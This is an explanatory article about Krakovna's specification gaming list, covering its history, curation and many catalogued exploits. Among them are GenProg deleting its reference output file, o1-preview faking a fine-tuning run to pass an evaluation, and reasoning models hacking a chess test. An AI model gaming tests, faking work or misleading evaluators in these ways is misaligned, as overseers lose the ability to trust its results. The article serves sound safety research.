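# The Crowdsourced List of Specification Gaming Examples in AI

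## What is the specification gaming list, and how was it made?

The specification gaming list is a public spreadsheet of cases in which an AI system satisfied its objective as written but didn't do what its designers wanted. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at the AI laboratory DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), started it in April 2018 and has maintained it since. Each row, or entry, describes one case and names its source. Anyone can propose a case through an online form, and Krakovna decides which to include. The cases go back to the early 1980s, and most come from games and simulations, where a programmer has to express a goal as a score. People who work on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, cite the list when they argue that objectives are hard to write down correctly. Krakovna has done plenty of other research, but according to the speaker biography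 in Tufts University's *Paradigms of AI alignment*, she is often best known for this spreadsheet.

### The Lego stacking case

One of the better-known entries comes from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* by Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017). The researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick from a table and stack it on a second brick nearby. They had modelled the arm closely on a real one in their laboratory. It had nine controllable joints, three of them in the fingers, and 7.5 seconds for each attempt.

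In reinforcement learning, which the team used, a program (the agent) tries actions, receives a number after each one, and shifts towards the behaviour that brought higher totals. Evolutionary algorithms, which produced many of the older cases on the list, repeatedly score a population of candidate designs, keep the best and vary them.

The rule that gives a learning agent its number is the reward function; people who work with evolutionary methods call theirs a fitness function. Popov and colleagues write the agent's aim in the usual way, as the expected sum of rewards

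$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1} r(x_t,u_t)\right]$$

where $x_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $u_t$ is what the agent does there, $r$ is the reward function, and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Training adjusts $\theta$, the settings of the agent's neural network, to push this sum up. What the designers had in mind appears nowhere in the expression unless they managed to get it into $r$.

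The obvious $r$ for this task is 1 when the bricks are stacked and 0 otherwise. Popov and colleagues tried it and confirmed that it doesn't work for learning the whole task from scratch. An arm that starts out moving at random will almost never grasp a brick and set it squarely on another, so it gets a long run of zeros and has nothing to learn from. They therefore used reward shaping, which adds rewards for intermediate steps to make a task easier to learn. In their published scheme, the agent gets 0.125 for bringing its fingers close to the first brick, 0.25 for having that brick at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 for a finished stack. Some versions add a reward that rises smoothly as the agent gets closer.

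At that stage, the designers wanted the arm to grasp the brick firmly. They rewarded the brick's height because the simulator could readily supply its position and, as they explain in their table of rewards, a brick can only be that high if the arm is holding it. A measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants is a proxy. Whether this sensible-looking proxy works depends on which point on the brick is measured.

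While designing the rewards, Popov and colleagues at one stage picked the wrong reference point, and the arm learned to earn the grasping reward by flipping the brick over. *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind blog post by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), explains that the reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face. Flipping the brick put that face on top, a brick's height above the table, so the arm could earn the reward without lifting or stacking the brick.

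A system's specification is everything that tells it what to achieve, chiefly the reward function but also the training environment and any instructions. Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome. When the arm flipped the brick, it satisfied the rule about height but did not place one brick on top of another, as intended.

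A reader of a forum copy of *Specification gaming* asked why the arm didn't set the upturned brick on top of the other one, which would have raised its bottom face even higher. The reader guessed that the arm had settled for something easy and close at hand, which is probably right. According to the entry on the list, the reward depended on getting the bottom face above a certain threshold, in which case extra height would have earned nothing. The flip also wasn't the most rewarding behaviour available, if it was rewarded at the rate in the final table. An attempt lasts 150 steps, so at 0.25 points a step, a brick that counts as grasped throughout earns at most 37.5 points, whereas the arms that stacked reliably averaged more than 100. The training process had found some easy points and stuck there. An agent can therefore game a bad reward function by reaching a local maximum, without finding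 the true one.

Shaping is a well-known way to create such peaks. Krakovna and colleagues note that shaping rewards can change which behaviour is optimal unless they are "potential-based". That condition has a simple form. The designer assigns every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, roughly how promising it is, and pays the agent for each move from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

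An agent gains reward for approaching the goal and loses the same amount for backing away. Over a long run these rewards cancel down to a term that depends only on where the agent began, so no behaviour can exploit them. A fixed reward for every step a brick spends above a set height carries no such guarantee. Popov and colleagues warn in general terms that shaping usually alters the solution to the problem, and that in complex tasks a small mistake can ruin learning.

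The paper lists two more failures from the same period of reward design. In one, the rewards for reaching and grasping produced a grip that was no good for stacking. In the other, the agent held on to the brick and would not stack it, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. This last failure also looks like specification gaming and is arguably the most instructive of the three, but only the flip made it onto the list. The team later corrected the rewards, started some attempts partway through the task, and got policies that stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. The flip takes up part of one sentence in the paper, plus a clip in the accompanying video.

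### The collections that Krakovna merged

Examples of specification gaming are easy to lose when a paper mentions them only briefly. Researchers had shared such stories for years, and by early 2018 several people were collecting them. In *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a blog post dated 2 April, Krakovna (2018) combined those collections into one master list and asked readers to send in missing examples. She thanked Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan. Her later account of the work adds Joel Lehman, and the spreadsheet containing the list also credits Stuart Armstrong.

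The spreadsheet has a credit column, so we can count roughly how many entries came from each of the five earlier collections. A third party saved a text copy of the spreadsheet in April 2024 under the title *Specification Gaming Examples*. That copy has 62 entries, and 26 of them credit at least one of the five collections.

Joel Lehman and colleagues, whose *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) gathers anecdotes from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms, are credited with 12 entries, more than anyone else. Janelle Shane, who writes about the oddities of AI systems, shares the credit for four of them. One of the 12 describes a program that evolved to land aircraft and got a perfect score by creating forces so large that the simulator's arithmetic overflowed and registered them as zero. Two further entries cite the same work as their original source but have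 no one in the credit column.

The list credits Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, with ten examples. His collection is a section of a web essay about an old legend that a neural network trained to recognise tanks had really learned something else about the photographs. His examples include a simulated bicycle that circled its goal and a text generator that produced obscenities after a coding error reversed the sign of its reward. Four of the ten cite sources from 2019, after the list had gone up, so after first merging his collection, Krakovna evidently kept drawing on it as he added to it, or he kept sending her examples.

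The other three are each credited with two entries, some of them shared. The Lego case and an evolved circuit that would only work with a logic gate connected to nothing both came by way of Irpan (2018), *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, a long and sceptical essay on the state of the field. A forum post by Stuart Armstrong on AIs behaving badly supplied two more: the computer-controlled ships in the game *Elite Dangerous* that turned up with extremely powerful weapons, and Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s, part of which earned credit by inserting its own name as the author of other parts' valuable work. Catherine Olsson, an AI researcher with a list of her own, shares credit with Armstrong for Eurisko and with Branwen for a four-legged walker that had to carry a ball on its back and wedged it into a leg joint instead.

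These figures are minimums, because eight entries credit no one, including the one about the famous boat that circled a lagoon hitting the same targets and never finished its race. When several people had collected the same story, the column may also name only one of them. Olsson's count suggests this, since it is small for someone Krakovna singled out for thanks.

In June 2018, Irpan added a note to his essay asking readers who wanted to cite one of its examples to cite the paper the example came from. The spreadsheet makes that easy because it lists the original source and the person who passed the case on in separate columns. A reader who uses the Lego entry, for example, can cite Popov without having read Irpan's essay.

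### From submission to row

The other 28 credited entries came from individuals, talks, the form and, in one case, a Tumblr blog. Krakovna has described the list as crowdsourced, and it is, but three of her co-authors on the 2020 blog post, Jan Leike, Matthew Rahtz and Ramana Kumar, account for seven of those entries, with five from Leike alone.

Four credits read simply "Anonymous form submission". One of these submissions concerned a talk from 2019 by a programmer named Chew, who had rebuilt AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. In the saved copy it has become this row:

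| Column | Content |
|---|---|
| Title | Go pass |
| Description | A reimplementation of AlphaGo learns to pass forever if passing is an allowed move |
| Video / Image | link to a video |
| Authors | Chew, 2019 |
| Original source | A Funny Thing Happened On The Way to Reimplementing AlphaGo in Go |
| Original source link | link to the slides |
| Source / Credit | Anonymous form submission |
| Source link | empty |

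Krakovna decides which submissions to the form are added to the list. The 2018 post, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, acknowledges that the category is somewhat vague and restricts it to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions", which excludes agents that are merely bad at their task. In her December 2019 retrospective, Krakovna wrote that she checks whether a submission fits the definition of specification gaming or is simply a surprising behaviour or solution. A surprising solution can be exactly what the designers hoped for. The stock example is Move 37, which AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. The move astonished human experts and helped AlphaGo achieve its intended goal of winning the game.

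The brick lying upside down on a table is an obvious case, but the test can be hard to apply to others. Krakovna and colleagues admit that good and bad surprises lie on a spectrum, with no objective way to tell them apart. For example, the list still includes an entry on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in which an agent exploits a flaw that makes a key reappear. A note in brackets warns that the reappearing key may be an intended feature of the game, in which case the agent was just playing well.

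Examples from language models are harder to classify. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, Krakovna said that someone has to judge whether each one is specification gaming or a capability failure. If a model gives a wrong answer that pleases the user, it may be exploiting a flaw in how it was rewarded during training, or it may be unable to answer correctly, and the text alone often isn't enough to tell which.

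The top of the saved copy has a link to the form and, beside it, a link to a separate list for goal misgeneralisation, in which a system pursues an unintended goal in new situations even though its specification was correct. A submission about an AI system that plainly did the wrong thing may therefore belong on that list instead.

Krakovna says that once an example is on the list, she puts it into a common format and sometimes clarifies or shortens the summary. She credits other people with the hard work of finding and summarising the examples. The editing has been light in places. Eight of the 62 descriptions in the saved copy are only a quotation from the source, and others are a single line that omits important details. The one about Go, for example, leaves out what reward made passing forever a good strategy. Without that, a reader can't tell what kind of mistake the designer made, or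 even whether this is specification gaming.

Peter Vamplew, a reinforcement-learning researcher, later helped Krakovna write more structured descriptions. He already had an entry on the list, about a Lego robot he had reported on in 2004. The robot could turn left, turn right or go forward, and it received a reward for staying on a track. When it came to a curve, it avoided the curve by alternating left and right turns, which moved it backwards along the straight section.

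The structured format replaces the single free description with separate fields for the intended goal, the behaviour, and the misspecified goal. In one example, the intended goal is for a creature in a physics simulator to stick to the ceiling for as long as possible. The misspecified goal is to maximise the creature's average height during the run, and the behaviour is to exploit a bug in the physics engine and snap out of bounds. The older description of this case contained all of this information, but many of the others did not. With a separate field for the misspecified goal, whoever writes the entry has to find out what it was. This matters because calling a case specification gaming is a claim about the gap between the two goals.

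### Growth and upkeep

The list had 30 entries when Krakovna posted it in April 2018. Another 20 had come in through the form by the time she wrote her retrospective. *Lessons from Victoria Krakovna*, a page of quotations from her writing, dates the retrospective to 20 December 2019. On 21 April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues put the total at around 60.

The AI Impacts interview gives the number of examples on the list as "over 70". The interview dates from 2023 or slightly before. AI Impacts last changed its *Summary of an interview on the strength of the evidence* on 12 October 2023, according to the page history, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), published the same month, draws on the same series of interviews. The count therefore holds as of October 2023 and doesn't reflect anything Krakovna has added or removed since.

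The list's growth clearly slowed, even though these counts are rounded. It gained 20 entries in its first twenty months and about ten in the next four, then perhaps a dozen in three and a half years. The saved copy also suggests a slowdown. Ten of its 62 entries cite sources from 2019, one cites a source from 2021, and none cites anything later, although its owner stored it in 2024. It has fewer entries than Krakovna had mentioned the year before, so it is probably an older version of the spreadsheet and doesn't show that she stopped adding cases in 2021. But most of the list clearly took shape between 2018 and 2020, and its contents reflect what AI researchers were building then.

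Later forum posts still link to *Specification gaming examples in AI*, including one from July 2026 about language models that administer electric shocks in a version of Milgram's obedience experiment.

Krakovna estimated in the retrospective that she had spent around ten hours creating and maintaining the list up to then, and she wondered what other easy and useful things the field had overlooked. Ten hours is about twelve minutes for each of the 50 entries, which is enough to read a summary, decide whether it describes a hack, and tidy the wording. She has never claimed to check the experiments themselves, which would take longer, so readers depend on the original source and whoever summarised it for the facts of a case.

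The list spread further than Krakovna had expected, which she put down to its being fun, standardised, up to date, comprehensive and collaborative. She had seen many people post their favourite examples on Twitter. She thought that a spreadsheet in a standard format was easier to refer to, and that people who could contribute an example felt some ownership of the list. *Lessons from Victoria Krakovna* quotes her conclusion that outreach about AI safety works better when it is "fun and easy for people to engage with". She had also found the list useful in her own work, both for arguing that nobody can close such loopholes one at a time and for distinguishing the exploitation of a badly designed reward from interference with how a reward is implemented.

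Her explanation is an impression based on what she saw people post, and we can't test what would have happened in 2018 without the spreadsheet. It partly fits what is known about the earlier collections. They were also fun to read and held many of the same stories, but they were scattered across an essay on tanks, a forum post, a paper on digital evolution and a critique of deep reinforcement learning. Someone who half remembered the robot arm that cheated at Lego had no single place to look for it. One reader of the 2018 post thought the list might someday become a wiki that reviewers could add to, but Krakovna kept the form and the final say over what goes in.

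## Which cases does the list contain?

*Specification Gaming Examples*, a third party's copy of the list with 62 entries, is the easiest version to count. Krakovna's live spreadsheet was already longer in 2023, and she may have reworded or dropped some entries, so counts from the copy only roughly match the current list.

Reinforcement learning accounts for 29 of the 62 entries and evolutionary search for 26. Of the remaining seven, two are about Eurisko, three are about a program called PlayFun that plays Nintendo games, one is about a network that translates images, and one is about the ships in *Elite Dangerous*.

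| Method | Source from 2015 or earlier | Source from 2016 or later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 | 26 | 29 |
| Other | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 26 | 36 | 62 |

A few rows could be classified differently. One agent learned to play *Doom* by an evolutionary method, although people usually discuss it alongside reinforcement learning. The "evolved creatures" include a walking creature built by the YouTuber Code Bullet, but its row doesn't name the method. The entry on a Roomba vacuum cleaner has no date and counts as recent here.

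The two main groups belong to different periods, partly because the field changed when deep neural networks made reinforcement learning practical for video games in the mid-2010s. The split also reflects how the cases happened to be collected. The 12 entries that credit Lehman and colleagues for passing on a case all cite sources from 2015 or earlier. Without them, the list would have six early evolutionary cases instead of 18.

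The sources date from 1983 to 2021. Ten entries cite a source from before 2000, six cite one from the following decade, and 32, just over half, cite one from 2017 to 2019. A source can be much later than the events it describes. Two entries give Lehman's collection itself as the original source, so they count as 2018 regardless of when the experiments took place.

About 25 entries concern games, from tic-tac-toe and Go to *Sonic the Hedgehog*, and about 25 concern simulations, mostly of bodies and robots. Seven concern ordinary software or data. Only about five involve physical hardware: two evolved circuits, Vamplew's Lego robot, the Roomba and, judging from its row, a robot arm that learned to satisfy an image classifier.

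Agents do most of their training in games and simulations. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes that Krakovna helped to write, points out that games take few resources to simulate and often run faster than real time. An agent can crash a simulated boat as often as its training requires, so it gets far more chances to stumble on a loophole than it would with a real boat.

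### Creatures that fall and clap

Three entries come from Karl Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994). Sims bred simulated creatures whose bodies evolved along with their movements. When he bred them for speed, some grew very tall and fell over instead of learning to walk, which gave them a high velocity while they fell.

A textbook calculation shows why this pays. If a stiff, uniform pole of height $h$ tips over about its foot, its tip hits the ground at a speed of

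$$v=\sqrt{3gh}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. The tip of a one-metre pole lands at about 5.4 metres per second and that of a ten-metre pole at about 17, which is faster than any human sprinter. The average speed over the fall also grows with the square root of the height. Evolution can add height a little at a time and gain from each addition, whereas legs only pay once several parts work together. The trick does depend on a short test. A fallen tower stays where it is, and in a long enough run a creature that shuffled along steadily would overtake it.

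Other creatures in Sims's experiments gained energy from nowhere by clapping body parts together, because of a bug in the simulator's collision detection. Others reached unrealistic speeds by twitching, which accumulated small errors in the simulation. The row on clapping doesn't explain the bug, but the row on the soft robots of Cheney and colleagues (2013) more clearly describes what is probably a similar one. A simulator advances in small time steps. Cheney's robots pushed parts of their bodies into the floor between two steps, before the simulator registered a collision, and the simulator then applied a force to push them out.

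In simulators that treat this force like a spring, we can work out the gain. A part moving at speed $v$ can sink up to $v\,\Delta t$ into an obstacle during a step of length $\Delta t$. If the spring has stiffness $k$, the simulator then adds energy of up to

$$E=\tfrac{1}{2}k\,(v\,\Delta t)^2$$

that no muscle supplied. A harder impact brings more of it, so breeding for speed also breeds for harder clapping.

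Krcah (2008) bred creatures for jumping and scored them by the height of the block that started closest to the ground. He presumably chose the lowest block so that a creature couldn't score just by being tall. The creatures developed a long vertical pole and flipped over, which swung that block into the air. The Lego arm that flipped its brick exploited almost the same weakness nine years later.

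### Forces too large for the simulator

In a case from Feldt (1998), a program landed aircraft by creating forces so large that they overflowed to zero. A good landing presumably meant small forces, so these landings looked ideal.

Overflow happens because a computer stores a number in a fixed number of bits. In the simplest case, a system with $n$ bits for a whole number keeps only the remainder

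$$F_{\text{stored}} = F \bmod 2^{n}$$

so that in 16-bit arithmetic a force of 65,536 units comes out as 0. Feldt's simulator may have handled numbers differently, but the effect on the score was the same. Any real landing, however gentle, puts some force on the aircraft. A landing violent enough to wreck it registered no force at all and got a perfect score.

This makes the aircraft case worse than the Lego one in one respect. With more exploration, the Lego arm could have found that stacking earned a higher reward, but a better search would not have helped Feldt, because the exploit already had a perfect score.

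The newest entry in the saved copy involves the same kind of error. Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to control Half Cheetah, a simulated runner that researchers often use as a test, and rewarded it for forward velocity. The agent's spinning caused an overflow error. In another entry, a genetic algorithm looked for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and put all the atoms in the same place, an edge case that the physics model didn't handle.

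### The oscillator that became a radio

Bird and Layzell (2002) used physical hardware, so a poor simulator can't explain their case. They let an evolutionary algorithm configure transistors on a board of programmable switches to produce an oscillator, a circuit that takes in power and puts out a steady wave. An oscillator normally needs capacitors to set its rhythm. According to Dharna and colleagues, Bird and Layzell left them out on purpose to see whether evolution would use some property of the hardware that an engineer would ignore.

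Under their three-part score, a circuit earned points for producing any measurable signal, for getting close to 25 kilohertz (25,000 cycles a second), and for holding its frequency steady. The points for producing any signal were a kind of reward shaping, which gave the algorithm something to improve on before any circuit could oscillate.

One circuit got a nearly perfect score, but its output frequency jumped about when the researchers viewed it on an oscilloscope. They found that the circuit had evolved into a radio receiver. The printed tracks on the board acted as an aerial, and the circuit amplified radio waves from nearby computers in the laboratory.

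This circuit could score well because the score rewarded amplifying a signal even when the signal was noise, and measured steadiness over only two milliseconds. At 25 kilohertz that is 50 cycles, and some stray radio signals hold steady for that long. A short test would have helped Sims's falling creatures in the same way. In a room without computers, the circuit would presumably have had nothing to amplify.

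An engineer could have simulated the board perfectly and still missed the exploit, because the useful signal came from outside the board. Dharna and colleagues conclude that once a search runs in the real world, anything that can influence the score becomes part of the task. One case is weak evidence for such a general claim, but the evolved circuit that needed a disconnected logic gate also supports it.

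### Programs that pass their tests

The list includes two entries from Weimer (2013) about GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs. GenProg evolves variants of a program and scores each one with tests.

One of the programs was supposed to sort a list. The evaluation checked whether its output was in sorted order, which for items $y_1$ to $y_n$ means

$$y_1 \le y_2 \le \dots \le y_n$$

GenProg's repair made the sorting program return an empty list every time. An empty list has no two items in the wrong order, so it passed the tests. The tests didn't check that the output contained the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Programmers take that for granted when asked to sort a list, which is probably why nobody tested for it.

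For another repair, the evaluation compared the program's output with trusted output stored in a text file. GenProg produced a version that deleted the file and output nothing. With nothing to compare, the evaluation evidently found no difference.

A stricter test would have ruled out the empty list. It wouldn't have helped with the deleted file, because the program could delete the trusted file its output was compared against. To prevent that, the tester has to keep the file somewhere the program can't write to.

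GenProg changes code more or less blindly and keeps the versions that pass the tests, so it doesn't need to understand what a test is for. Returning nothing is a much easier change to find than a correct repair. Many of the exploits on the list are similarly crude solutions that are easier to find than the intended one.

### The boat and other endless loops

Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, then at the AI company OpenAI, reported in 2016 on an agent that played *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. They had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games and used its existing score, assuming that this would reflect how well the agent raced. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent learned to score points this way instead of racing.

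The boat-racing agent found an isolated lagoon where it circled and knocked over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Along the way it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track. Dharna and colleagues quote the original account, in which the agent's average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players. That score was also higher than any boat could get by completing the course normally.

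The accounts differ slightly on what the reward was. Krakovna and colleagues describe it as a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track. Dharna and colleagues say that using the in-game score as the reward was the convention at the time. Both can be right if the game's makers built the shaping into the score. Points for targets keep human players moving along the course, and they also know that it's a race.

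Suppose that each target is worth $p$ points, that the course has $N$ of them, and that finishing brings a bonus $B$. A boat that completes the race and hits each target once gets $pN+B$. A boat in the lagoon hits three targets every $\tau$ seconds, so circling pays better after any time $T$ for which

$$\frac{3pT}{\tau} > pN + B$$

If the run has no time limit and later points count in full, the points from circling keep growing and eventually exceed any fixed prize for finishing. A bigger prize only delays this. A time limit, a steep discount on later rewards or a different course could change which strategy scores higher. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have learned to circle forever without the lagoon, or with the targets in slightly different places. So you can't tell whether a reward is safe from the reward function alone.

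Anyone who had seen only the 20 percent figure would have concluded that the agent raced better than people do. Its designers had to watch it play to learn that it didn't.

Several other agents on the list learned similar loops. In *Elevator Action*, one stayed on the first floor and killed the first enemy over and over for a small reward. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent used a precise sequence of actions to stay in the treasure room and collect points without limit. A pinball agent nudged the table, without using the flippers, to keep the ball rolling back and forth over one high-scoring switch.

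Two entries concern *Q\*bert*, an arcade game in which the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and completes each round by changing the colour of all of them. Both come from a 2018 study in which Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested evolutionary methods on Atari games. In one, the agent lured an enemy into following it off the edge. The agent lost a life by jumping, but the enemy's fall earned it enough points for an extra life, so it could repeat this forever.

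In the other, stranger case, the agent played in a way that set off a bug in the game. The second round never began, the platforms started to blink, and the agent kept gaining points until its score was close to a million within the time allowed. Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that they didn't know why this happened. The only bad proxy a human designer had to choose was the game's own score. People had played the game for decades with the bug in it.

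Whether this was a failure depends on the purpose of the experiment. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish between developing learning algorithms and building agents that do what people intend. For someone who uses Atari games to compare algorithms, it doesn't matter whether the agent wins through a loophole, and finding one may even be a good sign. On that view the million points are a genuine result, though they aren't evidence that the agent is good at *Q\*bert* as people understand the game.

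Some agents used loops to keep winning points, while others found ways to avoid losing. PlayFun paused *Tetris* just before defeat and left it paused. An agent in *Road Runner* killed itself at the end of the first level to avoid losing in the second. In a strategy game, AIs that lost were more likely to drop out of the population, and several evolved ways to crash the game. One tic-tac-toe player made invalid moves very far away on the board, which made its opponents run out of memory and crash.

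The tic-tac-toe case is perhaps the hardest of these to attribute to a flawed score, since the player did win. Its designers meant it to win by playing tic-tac-toe but hadn't stated this.

### Hide-and-seek

The same goes for OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, which had simple goals. Baker and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train two teams in a simulated playground with walls, ramps and boxes. They rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for finding them, and gave the hiders a head start. The researchers hoped that competition would lead both teams to invent strategies like those people might use.

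In the hide-and-seek game, each new strategy pushed the other side to find an answer, up to a point. The hiders learned to push boxes into the gaps in their shelter and lock them in place, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls.

Some of the answers came from faults in the simulation. In early versions the playground had no edges, and hiders learned to pick up an object and run away with it forever. In the list's version they carry a box, but Dharna and colleagues describe them running backwards while holding up a wall between themselves and the seekers, which explains the trick better. The researchers enclosed the playground and added a penalty for leaving it.

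In an exploit called box surfing, seekers brought a box up to a locked ramp, climbed on top of it, and rode it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because agents in the simulation moved by applying a force to themselves, even when they weren't on the ground, so an agent holding on to the box could take it along. A real person standing on a crate can't move it across the floor by pulling on it, because every pull on the crate pushes back on the person.

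Hiders found that pushing a ramp into a corner at a particular angle sent it through the wall and out of play, so the seekers couldn't use it. Seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at a certain angle launched them into the air.

In *CoastRunners*, a boat got the high score without racing. In the hide-and-seek case, however, the seekers who surfed on boxes did find the hiders, so the reward matched the stated goal. Surfing instead violated the researchers' unstated assumption that agents would move more or less as people do. This case belongs on the list only because Krakovna counts the simulated world as part of the specification.

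Competition also changes which flaws matter. An agent on its own may never need to ride on a box. But once the hiders had locked the ramps, a seeker that discovered box surfing won games that other seekers lost, so training reinforced the behavior.

### Learned judges and learned worlds

When a goal is hard to put into a formula, designers can show a system examples instead. In an entry from Singh (2019), a robot had to push a green object onto a red marker. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish images of the finished task from other images, then used its estimated probability of success as the reward.

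The classifier eventually gave a success probability of 1.0 although the robot had not completed the task. The robot had moved its arm in a peculiar way that produced an image unlike any in the training set, and the classifier had learned to distinguish successes only from the failures in that set.

We can write a learned reward as

$$\hat r(s)=r(s)+\varepsilon(s)$$

where $r(s)$ is what the designer would say about a situation $s$ and $\varepsilon(s)$ is the classifier's error. Training pushes up the sum. If pushing the object onto the marker is difficult and waving the arm about is easy, the agent may do better by finding a large $\varepsilon$ than by raising $r$. The classifier can be accurate on average and still go wrong this way, because the agent's search takes it to the situations where the error is largest and in its favour.

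Four entries on Atari games describe agents that exploited errors in a reward model, which learns from human judgments and supplies the reward in place of a hand-written rule. The model rewarded shots that narrowly missed a spider in *Hero*, actions that seemed to lead to the capture of a suspect in *Private Eye*, and a movement that looked like the start of grabbing a key in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agents learned to repeat these actions. In *Pong*, the model mistakenly gave high reward for bouncing the ball back and forth.

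Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) went further and had networks learn the whole game world. They recorded play from a version of *Doom* in which monsters shoot fireballs at the player. One network learned to compress each frame into a short code, and a second learned to predict what would come next. Together they formed a playable imitation of the game. The researchers then trained a small controller entirely inside this imitation, because simulating the original game is often slower and takes more computing power.

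The controller did very well in the imitation by moving in a way that kept the monsters from firing. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could move so that the fireball vanished. Nothing like this is possible in the real game. According to the researchers, whom Dharna and colleagues quote, the controller had access to the predicting network's hidden state, roughly the imitation's working memory, which a human player never sees. It could steer the network into situations that were rare or absent in its training data, where the predictions were wrong.

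An entry on model-based planning, from Mishra and colleagues (2017), describes the same fault. A planner that looks for the best route through a learned model tends to choose a route through the parts that were learned least well.

Specification gaming can also occur without evolution or reinforcement learning. CycleGAN, the image translator on the list, learns to turn images of one kind into another and back. Chu and colleagues (2017) trained it to turn an aerial photograph into a convincing street map, then turn that map back into something close to the original photograph.

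In one case, a network that converted aerial photographs into street maps and back encoded the detail of the photographs in faint variations of the maps' pixels, which people can't see. A street map leaves out almost everything in an aerial photograph, so reconstructing the photograph should in principle require guesswork, but the network's reconstructions were too accurate for that. For example, a white roof with a pattern of black dots became a flat grey patch on the map, and the dots came back in the right places in the reconstruction.

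The designers wanted the network to learn what a building or road looks like in each kind of image. Their rule checked that the map looked right and that the photograph could be reconstructed from it. Hiding the photograph inside the map satisfied both checks, and may have been the only way to satisfy them well, since an ordinary map doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct the photograph.

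### Language models

The saved copy has only one entry on a language model, the 2019 text generator whose reward had the wrong sign. The model was trained with rewards to continue pieces of text and received no written instructions.

The live spreadsheet contains at least one more case, according to a reader of it. The case comes from METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of advanced AI models. METR found that o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers, sometimes pretended to fine-tune another model to pass an evaluation. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, which takes time and can fail, so there was something to gain by faking it. This is the only case from 2024 to 2026 reported to be on the list.

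Many other cases could belong on the list. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* reports a series of attempts by models to cheat on METR's tasks in the first half of 2025. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, researchers told language models to win against a chess engine, and some of the models often hacked the test instead of playing. Krakovna may have added these cases to the list, but this is unconfirmed. Krakovna's co-authors on *AI Finds A Way*, including Dharna, keep a separate public collection that contains some recent cases, and they invite submissions.

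One case in that collection closely resembles the older entries. Pourcel and colleagues (2024) built a system called ACES to produce varied programming puzzles. One language model wrote a puzzle, and another read the code and labelled the skills a solver would need. They aimed to fill an archive with puzzles for every combination of skills.

In a test that started with only three puzzles in the archive, the writing model began adding long comments to the top of its code. The comments described the puzzle as requiring skills such as tree traversal, even when the code was a simple script unrelated to trees. The labelling model copied these descriptions, and the archive filled up with puzzles that looked varied and difficult until the researchers hid the comments from the labelling model.

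The comments misled the labelling model in much the same way as the arm-waving misled Singh's classifier. Each relied on a sign that usually accompanies success but that the system being judged could produce without succeeding. But the writing model could produce a plausible false description immediately because it had already learned how people describe programming puzzles, whereas Singh's robot had to find the right movement through training.

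The larger difference is that the designer usually writes the goal into a request to a language model, and the model can use that description while it works. Sims wanted creatures that moved well, but his creatures received no instructions, so one that fell over was not ignoring any. They had bodies, a simulated floor and a score that determined which of them would reproduce.

A language model may also exploit a test on its first attempt. The radio circuit came from many rounds of selection on the same score it exploited. But when METR tests a finished model, the result doesn't usually feed back into the model's training, so whatever leads the model to cheat must have come from somewhere else, probably from earlier training on tasks with similar weaknesses.

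The person who shared METR's findings on a forum wrote that, unlike older systems, these models are smart enough to know that what they do is deceptive and that the company doesn't want it. The cheating alone doesn't establish this, because a model can also get a high score after misreading a task or losing track of it. Still, it makes sense to ask whether a system that has read its instructions knows it is being deceptive, while it makes no sense to ask this about a tower of blocks that topples over.

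The chess experiments give some idea of how much a prompt's wording can matter. The reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 often hacked the test without any encouragement. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work.

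## What counts as gaming, and how can the cases be sorted?

The saved copy of the list has no column for the kind of failure, so anyone who wants categories has to create them. Krakovna has contributed to three sets of categories, in 2019, 2020 and 2026. The boundaries between categories differ across the three, partly because each set classifies different things.

### Gaming and tampering

In her 2019 retrospective, Krakovna used the list to distinguish reward gaming from reward tampering. In reward gaming, the designer chose the wrong reward function and the agent exploits it. Her example was the boat that circled a lagoon, because its score was a bad definition of racing well. In reward tampering, the choice of reward function may be fine, but its implementation has a fault or it is part of the environment, where the agent can affect it. Her example was the *Q\*bert* agent that triggered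 the bug with the blinking platforms.

"Tampering" is a strong word for what happened in *Q\*bert*, where the agent only made moves that any player could make. Krakovna saw this difficulty. Her category covered both exploited bugs and control of the reward channel, the route by which the reward reaches the agent, and she regarded the two as different in quality. There were many cases of exploited bugs, but she wrote that there were no real examples yet of an agent gaining control of the reward channel, probably because the agents of the day had too few actions available.

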